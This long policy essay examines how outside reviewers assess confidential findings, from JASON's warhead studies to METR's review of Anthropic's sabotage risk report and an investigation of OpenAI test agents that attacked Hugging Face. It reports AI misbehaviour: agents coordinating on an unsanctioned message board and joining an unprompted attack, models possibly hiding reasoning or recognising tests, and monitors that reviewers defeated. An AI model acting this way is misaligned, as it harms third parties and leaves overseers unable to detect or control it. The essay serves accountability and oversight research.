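The Department of Agriculture had cited the same exemption to withhold JASON's 2016 crop study, and its refusal was still under appeal in April 2019, according to Aftergood. That study was also eventually released. The NNSA had also marked its summary as "critical technology", a reason unlikely to apply to a crop study.

The Pentagon gave a newer reason for withholding information when it removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports on weapons tests from its public website on 30 July 2026. It said adversaries could use AI to combine "disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Only people with a military-standard identity card can now read the reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The reports and the GAO's yearly assessment had been the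 public's two main sources on the condition of major weapons programmes. Earlier in 2026, defence officials had blocked the release of a separate GAO report on the F-35 fighter by marking it "controlled unclassified information".

Senator Elizabeth Warren said that hiding malfunctions could cost service members their lives. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a group that monitors federal agencies, argued that the removal was also unlawful. He said a 1983 law requires the testing office to issue unclassified annual reports that need no limits on distribution, and a 2011 law requires the Pentagon to post them online. The Pentagon had briefly taken the reports down once before, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but still gave news organisations printed copies.

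The worry about combining details is reasonable, and it predates AI, since the 2009 executive order has a rule on combined facts. AI makes the combining easier, so going through a collection that once needed a team of analysts might now take an afternoon. But removing the reports in 2026 does little about the ones that foreign governments could have copied during the previous 25 years. It mainly hinders people who had not saved them, and it keeps future reports from everyone without a card.

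The Pentagon's version of the argument also has no obvious limit, because almost any technical fact could contribute to some profile of a weapon, including the facts in JASON's summaries. The Pentagon did not classify the test reports, so it did not have to meet the executive order's standard of damage to national security, and it published no example of a harmful combination. A reader who compares the 2006, 2019 and 2026 texts on plutonium can already learn that signs of aging appeared after 2010 and that the laboratories were increasing margins by changing the boost gas. The NNSA approved the first two texts for the public and eventually released the third.

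## 2017 to 2026: outside reviewers of confidential AI safety findings

In January 2017 JASON told the Pentagon that it saw no sign of a revolution in AGI. Since then, AI companies have let researchers from other organisations read confidential evidence about their models and publish conclusions. The NNSA has also tested one company's models on a top-secret system. As with JASON's warhead studies, the public cannot see all the evidence behind these reviews, but most of the reviewers are bound by a contract with a company rather than by secrecy law.

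### JASON's 2017 report on AI

The Pentagon asked for advice on AI, and JASON responded with an unclassified report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. The Federation of American Scientists described it as a review of current AI research and its potential uses in defence. JASON expected most future military systems to include AI, mainly as an aid to people.

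JASON gave AGI much less weight. ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* quotes JASON's definition of AGI research as the attempt to build machines that can "successfully perform any task a human might do". It also quotes JASON's view that the field's fame was "disproportionate to its size or present level of success" and that there were "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* reports that JASON also dismissed fears about humanity's survival as at best "uninformed".

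The remark about "present signs" is defensible as a description of early 2017, when most AI systems did a single task, such as recognising images, but it was a poor guide to the next decade. That June, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. By July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and hundreds of them joined an attack on another company, though nobody had told them to. People still dispute whether such systems count as AGI, and JASON's definition, which covers any human task, would probably exclude them. But an official who relied on JASON's advice would have had little reason to prepare for them.

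Secrecy did not cause the misjudgement, because the research was mostly public. A panel with more AI specialists might not have done better, since many of them also thought AGI was distant. But findings about AI go out of date much faster than findings about plutonium. JASON's 2006 finding on plutonium pits was still relevant to its study 20 years later. A panel on AI could set a date for its finding to expire, or name in advance the results that should reopen the question, such as one system performing well in many unrelated subjects. That might also discourage headlines like those in ITPro and Motherboard, which turned a remark about the present into a prediction.

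### METR and the sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Sabotage risk is the danger that a model acting on its own against its developers' intentions would contribute to a catastrophe. In the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that this risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". They argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

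Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, to review the argument before publication. The review lasted from 20 August to late October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team read the unredacted report, a draft review by another group inside Anthropic, and sample data from tests of the model's behaviour. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR explained that it takes no payment for such work but accepts free use of companies' models.

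METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. If training penalises a model for writing suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out, and people who monitor the text will miss them. Anthropic first said its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure "may not have been negligible", and revised parts of its report. Readers know about the correction because METR described the review process as well as its conclusions.

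Other checks were weaker. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to see whether theirs would match. It had completed only one interview by publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective compute from earlier models to Opus 4. Much of the review therefore depended on Anthropic answering honestly.

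Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts Anthropic had made to the report, which covered details such as how it trains its models and filters their training data. METR thought the cuts were justified on balance, either to prevent misuse or to protect commercial secrets, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in the text. The only cuts that mattered to METR's verdict concerned the differences between successive models. METR identified these and persuaded Anthropic to describe them in general terms. Readers could therefore tell where the gaps were and which ones affected the verdict, whereas outsiders had no such guide to JASON's secret appendix on plutonium.

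METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but listed three significant disagreements and nine minor ones. It thought Opus 4 might pursue bad aims "instinctually", without writing anything down, and might recognise when it was being tested. Anthropic could review METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, but made no changes. METR understood, only informally, that the company would look just for leaks.

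Anthropic's answers to METR's list remain private, but outsiders could test Opus 4 themselves because Anthropic had released it. METR had already measured the model's abilities in separate work.

METR again read an unredacted report, this time on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR 2026), and by 5 November 2026 it had published three more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. That makes five reviews in a little over a year, whereas JASON took 20 years to issue its three public verdicts on plutonium.

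METR accepted looser terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating companies could withdraw unannounced, so readers cannot tell whether a company with worse results dropped out. Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR marked such cuts only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

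### Government testers

In the NNSA's tests of Claude, the reviewer held the secrets, rather than the developer as is usual. Anthropic could not judge by itself whether an answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, since much of the relevant knowledge is classified. From April 2024, NNSA staff tested Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet for such answers. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top-secret environment.

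After a year of testing, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless, and tested it on artificial prompts. The NNSA then confirmed that the labels were right. Neither side had to show the other its most sensitive material, which was classified information for the NNSA and users' conversations for Anthropic.

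Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. A reader can work out from these figures what share of the prompts were harmful:

(1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300, so only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6 per cent of harmless conversations would have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them, so the perfect score was weak evidence about ordinary use. After Anthropic deployed the classifier, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, and a second tool then cleared them.

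The NNSA had put part of what it knew into a form a company could use. Anthropic's announcement described the safeguard but not what the testers had got Claude to reveal, so the public did not learn how dangerous the model had been.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests companies' models before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists it among the organisations that examined OpenAI's models. The UK institute assessed the models' cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and tried to break their safeguards. No outside tester had continuous access for more than three weeks, though at least one could use a version without the usual safety training or filters.

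The AI Security Institute publishes combined results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how models released at different times performed on cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, and on tasks that test whether a model could copy itself or help with AI research. Readers without access to the tasks can follow the trend but cannot repeat the measurements. It is unclear how much say developers have over what the Institute publishes about their models.

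### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

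OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, and both sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed in public. The agreement left out three more of METR's topics: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation. The Decoder reported that METR had asked for independent investigators to be able to run every model involved. Wijk and colleagues could not use the main one, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too.

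OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on its premises. It supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, then about 200 more, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and calculated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all, and supplied a much larger set. With about 1,300 transcripts, they traced 99 of 100 messages.

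Any reviewer who depends on a sponsor for documents could use this method if the sponsor also provides a full index to sample from. However, the test could not reveal messages missing from the message record, which OpenAI had also supplied.

Three people could not read such long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was among those involved in the incident. They warned that it made mistakes and that they would have found it hard to tell if it was misleading them.

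The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Under their agreement, they could describe the scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had contained more than 100. They stated at the top of the public report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admitted they had worried that a harsh process would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry had affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

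OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues had not seen that account and did not vouch for it. Hugging Face's own records gave outsiders one source that OpenAI did not control. Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents on 13 July, which matched the transcripts. In the Vela case, sheep thyroids had provided similarly independent evidence.

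| Review | Who chose and paid the reviewers | What they saw | Time | Control over publication | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's 2025 report | Anthropic chose METR; no payment | Unredacted report, internal review, private answers | About two months | Anthropic could review the text | Published evidence and the released models |
| NNSA on Claude | The NNSA used its own staff | Claude, in a top-secret environment | A year before work on the classifier | NNSA could keep its findings classified | Reported error rates |
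| UK AI Security Institute on OpenAI's models | A government body | Models before release | No more than three weeks of continuous access | Unclear | Combined results by type of task |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI invited them; free model use but no payment | About 1,300 transcripts, the message record, nine researchers | Six days on site | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Hugging Face's own records |

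### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow AI development, starting by having independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged the same day to admit such evaluators with "employee-like access".

Within a week, more than 100 people had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, to have no other significant business with the company, and to refuse any reward that depended on their findings. They also wanted each company to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation let the company remove almost any non-public information, which would be hard to reconcile with full editorial control.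 Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer, and warned that the scheme might achieve little if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a company could keep the pledge by working with a safety research group as its evaluator, without hiring an auditor.

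Anthropic announced its arrangement with outside evaluators on 15 October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that six METR employees had desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as colleagues. It withheld customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers, and the architecture of its models, which it feared might leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories set beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it considers the cuts excessive. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

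OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which introduced four groups:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside the company for four months, looking for attempts by models to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **Transluce** is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, as it explained in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
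- **METR** is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training based on rewards.
- **Goodfire** is studying models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

The last two descriptions come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which also quoted OpenAI linking the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

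These terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

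Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI could withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment. Apollo won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

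By December 2026 both companies had signed agreements with evaluators, but OpenAI's assessors had barely started. Transluce's six-week pilot could end on 25 December at the earliest, counting from its announcement, and Apollo's four-month assessment will run into 2027. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had already found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, after spending three weeks trying to defeat it.

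### Contracts and criminal law

METR is bound by contract to keep Anthropic's secrets. If METR broke the contract, Anthropic could sue and end the access, and other companies might stop inviting METR in. A cleared adviser who discloses state secrets may go to prison, and so has much more reason to stay silent when unsure whether a sentence reveals something secret.

A company can also waive its own confidentiality. Anthropic could promise METR that it would not veto publication, and could let METR complain about excessive cuts. The head of a state AGI project could not make the same promise alone, because classification rules bind the project as well as the reviewer. An official with the proper authority would have to approve the release. If the project's existence were secret, the adviser might not even be allowed to disclose that a review took place.

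Companies sell their models, so outsiders can test many of a reviewer's claims, but a government might never release an AGI system. This difference is already shrinking, since the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that the investigators could not run. Outsiders may still get evidence about a company through a lawsuit, which can force it to hand over documents. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". In a case about a secret federal programme, the government can ask the court to keep such documents out of evidence.

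In other respects the public has more power over a state project than over a private company. METR and Apollo work at OpenAI and Anthropic by invitation, and the White House accord does not legally oblige the companies to keep them. Congress ordered the NNSA to submit its plutonium research to JASON, and FOIA requests helped get the summary released. Neither FOIA nor an order to a federal agency would directly cover a private company's files. Congress could require a similar review when it funds a state AGI project, and the project would have no right to refuse.

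## When a paid reviewer's certificate informs the public

Congress can order a review of a secret project, but people who will never see the evidence still have to decide how much a favourable summary should reassure them, and what to conclude when the agency publishes nothing. Economists have studied both problems in ordinary markets, where sellers know more than their customers and companies pay the auditors who inspect them.

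### Why silence can be bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or make a vague claim, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, a buyer should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. By the same reasoning, a buyer should expect an unlabelled box to be empty. Any seller who has apples therefore does best to state the exact number.

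Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but can't falsify them. Buyers assume that whatever he hides is unfavourable, so he discloses everything. Milgrom also considered buyers who can absorb only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and buyers should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. People could read a two-page summary of a long secret report the same way if they knew that the sponsor had chosen which findings to include and roughly how many were left out.

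Dylan Spaulding reasoned in much the same way when the NNSA redacted its plutonium summary in July 2026. But the argument works only if the seller cannot lie, disclosure costs almost nothing, and buyers can check claims cheaply and know that the seller has the information. Milgrom acknowledged that his model took verification to an extreme, since it let buyers verify even a statement such as "I have reported everything I know".

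Secrecy breaks these conditions because readers cannot check a finding if the evidence is classified, and they may not know that a review took place. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses a similar case, in which a seller's test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces only good results, so when the seller is silent, buyers cannot tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive. They think less of the product than they would after a good result, but more of it than they would if the seller stayed silent and they knew the test had given a clear answer.

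Officials may also withhold good news. A reassuring finding can reveal how a weapon works, or an agency may restrict a report before it is finished. The plutonium summary contained a favourable finding about present weapons, which the NNSA at first blacked out with the rest.

An agency can also avoid finding out what a review would show. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) describes a seller who knows no more than the buyers and must pay for a test to learn more. In one possible outcome, the seller never buys the test, buyers infer nothing from the missing result, and the product sells for its expected value. If nobody expects a review of a secret programme, its managers can skip one without arousing suspicion.

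Grossman also proposed that sellers who cannot prove quality offer a warranty against a failure that anyone can observe. A buyer who will receive full compensation if a car breaks down does not need to know how well the factory built it. A secret programme can rarely offer such a warranty, because some failures would be too large to compensate, and a fault in a nuclear weapon might never show unless someone used it.

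### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose outsiders think a secret programme has a 30 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw. If a flaw exists, a panel has a 70 per cent chance of detecting it, and the panel never reports a flaw that does not exist. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that readers know how the sponsor decides what to release.

Among 1,000 programmes like this, 300 have the flaw. The panel finds it in 210 and misses it in 90. The panel also clears the 700 sound programmes, so it writes 790 favourable summaries and 210 adverse ones. If the sponsor publishes them all unchanged, the chance of a flaw after a favourable summary is

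90 / (90 + 700) = 90 / 790 ≈ 0.11

or about 11 per cent. The review has not ruled out the flaw, but it has cut the chance by almost two-thirds.

Now suppose that the sponsor turns half of the adverse findings into favourable ones. That adds 105 flawed programmes to the favourable group, and the chance becomes

(90 + 105) / (790 + 105) = 195 / 895 ≈ 0.22

or about 22 per cent. The summary still provides some reassurance, because half of the detected flaws come out. But readers who do not know about the rewriting will believe that the chance is 11 per cent, half of what it really is.

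A sponsor can also leave the findings alone and withhold some of them. If it withheld only the adverse summaries, silence would prove that the programme had a flaw, as in Grossman's argument. Suppose instead that it withholds every adverse summary and a random half of the favourable ones. The 395 favourable summaries it holds back include 45 from programmes whose flaw the panel missed. After silence, the chance of a flaw is

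(210 + 45) / (210 + 395) = 255 / 605 ≈ 0.42

or about 42 per cent. Silence is still bad news, but most of the silent programmes are sound.

The favourable summaries that do appear are as reliable as before, since 45 of those 395 programmes, again 11 per cent, have the flaw. Withholding summaries therefore reduces what readers can learn from the absence of a summary, whereas rewriting them makes the published ones less informative.

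Silence is weaker evidence still if readers do not know whether a review took place. Add another 1,000 programmes that nobody has reviewed, 300 of them flawed. The chance of a flaw after silence is then

(255 + 300) / (605 + 1,000) = 555 / 1,605 ≈ 0.35

or about 35 per cent, not much above the 30 per cent that outsiders started with. A sponsor could make silence more informative by announcing each review when it begins and setting a date for the summary.

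### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

Even a reviewer who never lies may disclose very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in some markets a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard.

Suppose products are worth anywhere from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and buyers assume any product without a certificate is worthless. A certifier who approves everyone can charge each seller almost $50, because an approved product sells for the average value of $50. If the certifier disclosed exact values instead, sellers whose products were worth less than $50 would not pay that fee. The certifier therefore earns more by approving everyone, and buyers learn nothing from the certificate.

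According to Lizzeri, competition can instead lead certifiers to reveal everything. For example, a rival might attract the owners of the best products by offering to prove exactly how good those products are. Buyers would then think less of the products left with the first certifier, so the owners of the better ones would want proof too.

Lizzeri's result for a single certifier also depends on the seller being unable to improve the product. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) notes that a certifier has to reveal information to give producers a reason to invest in quality. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) found that when sellers choose their quality, a certifier gives them more reason to make good products. Quality is still lower than it would be if buyers had full information. Managers of a secret programme can often fix a flaw, so a review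 with a detailed public result could give them a reason to fix it.

Lizzeri's explanation for vague certificates fits a cleared panel poorly, because the panel does not set its fee to extract the most money from those it reviews. In a closer comparison, *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) found that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a planner acting for society could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. The sponsor of a secret review often writes the questions, which gives it a similar choice.

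Pass/fail certificates are common even where nothing is classified. *Coarse Grades* contrasts two American labels for household products. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the product's exact energy use. Certifiers that award pass/fail labels typically keep the exact test results confidential. The SKIPJACK reviewers gave a similar kind of verdict on shortcut attacks, finding "no significant risk" without stating a margin.

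### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In Lizzeri's model, certifiers compete without lying, but pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat could lie, and competition for customers rewarded those who did. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

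Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one under the old rules. For the other group, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
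- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules to check the ordinary auditors' honesty. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants above the legal limit, but the repeat readings showed 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

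The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the experiment.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if one caps the most extreme readings, though Duflo and colleagues gave reasons to think those readings were genuine. The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This matches how the regulator behaved. It often threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity when they exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but rarely did so for small violations.

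Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses mattered by themselves. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that auditors and the people checking them might eventually collude.

### What carries over to secret reviews

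The central pool would be the easiest change to copy. Congress could pay for reviews from a fund that the reviewed agency does not control. JASON's fee for a study does not appear to depend on its findings, but its future work depends on sponsors, and two Pentagon offices have dropped the group. The gain in honesty might be smaller than in Gujarat, where auditors sold reports for less than the work cost. JASON has criticised agencies that were paying it, and nothing in its record resembles the faked readings in Gujarat.

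Random assignment would be harder, because very few groups have the clearances and knowledge to review a warhead, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. Even if only one panel were qualified, someone other than the project could appoint it, and the project could be barred from dismissing it.

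Repeat checks can work for measurements. A second cleared team could test the same plutonium samples, or run the same tests on an AI system, without being told the first team's results. But no team can wait a fortnight and measure again to check a judgement that a catastrophe is unlikely. This also makes it risky to pay reviewers for accuracy, because the sponsor could reward them only for agreeing with the second team, and both teams might have overlooked the same flaw.

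The fall in emissions depended on the regulator's power to punish. A cleared panel's honest report of a danger may have little effect if no one outside the project can stop or change it.

The experiment also did not get more plants to file audits. Plants that filed none risked closure, yet in each of the two years about 30 per cent of those under the new system did not file. That was not significantly different from the share under the old rules, where the researchers suspected that especially dirty plants were the ones not filing. Better pay and repeat checks made the auditors more honest, but a sponsor that controls publication could accept all of the experiment's reforms and still withhold every adverse summary.

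## What a cleared panel could certify and translate for a state AGI project

A government that built AGI in secret would hold the evidence about the system's safety and could withhold any review of it. By December 2026 the United States had no publicly known project like this, but several people had proposed or predicted one. President Trump had also ordered agencies to set up secret tests of private companies' models.

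### Plans for a state project

In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, and that its last stage would take place in a SCIF, a facility secured for classified work. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, quoted the recommendation and called the contest to build AGI a "suicide race". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) based its plan on the danger of espionage, claiming that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory.

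*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out how to oversee a state AGI project, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. The main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would empower the board to approve or forbid both training runs at each new level of computing power and the use of finished models inside the project. At set checkpoints, the project's staff would have to present a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board accepted the safety case. Board members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors working on site.

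Hastings-Woodhouse took the appointment rules for her AGI board from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities. The President appoints up to five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. The department must let the safety board into its facilities and answer its recommendations, but can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted the AGI board to have binding powers, and contrasted it with the four physicists who advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee in 1945. They were not full members, their advice was not binding, and the government had appointed them partly to appease scientists who were worried about using the bomb.

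The government's existing programmes provide for less outside review. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' computers and data so that AI can speed up scientific research. Its stated aim is not AGI, and it does not appear to include a panel of outside scientists to review safety.

The June 2026 order on AI security concerns models that companies build (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). According to IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, the director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to fall under the order. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. Hickok contrasted this process with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and keeps records that courts or independent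 experts can eventually examine. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A fellow at the Federation of American Scientists is working on a proposal to add independent assessment to the classified process (Federation of American Scientists, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026).

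The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026, is a task force and will not do AI research, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. It has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting it agreed to commission the President's science advisers to write a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). These advisers are the closest thing to outside scientific review in the Force's plans, but they include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (TweakTown, *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team*), who all run companies that sell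 AI chips or build models.

None of these plans appears to name JASON, or to ask a panel of cleared academic scientists to tell the public what it finds.

### Test results

Suppose a state project reports that its model never tried to copy itself to another computer during testing. To certify this, a panel would need to run the model itself. It would also need the test tasks, the grading rules and a record of every run, including any the project had discarded. The panel should repeat a random sample of the tests and add some of its own, which the project could not have trained the model to pass.

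The panel could then publish the number of runs. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, there is 95 per cent confidence that its true failure rate is below about

3 / n

so 300 clean runs put the rate below about 1 per cent. A project that gave the model 10,000 similar tasks a day might still see up to 100 failures a day. Anyone could work this out from one number that reveals nothing about how the model works, and would learn more from it than from the words "no significant risk".

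The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Hastings-Woodhouse warned that a model may recognise a test and hide its abilities or aims, so the panel should also publish how hard the testers tried to provoke bad behaviour. It could release tasks that the project no longer uses, so that outsiders could try them on public models and judge their difficulty, though they would still have to trust the panel that the secret model had passed. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposed a similar division for reviews of companies' models, in which the tests would be classified but the threshold for deciding which models need them would be public.

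### Incidents

An incident is harder to certify because the panel cannot reproduce it exactly. The panel would need the full logs, a preserved copy of the model and private interviews with the staff on duty at the time. It could check whether the project had handed over enough material by picking random entries from an index and asking for the records behind them, as in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

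That check does not help if someone altered the index. The project could guard against this by depositing a cryptographic hash of its logs with Congress every day. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. A spy who obtained a properly constructed hash would learn almost nothing about the logs. The panel could recompute the hash months later and see whether it matched, although a match would not show that the system had recorded everything.

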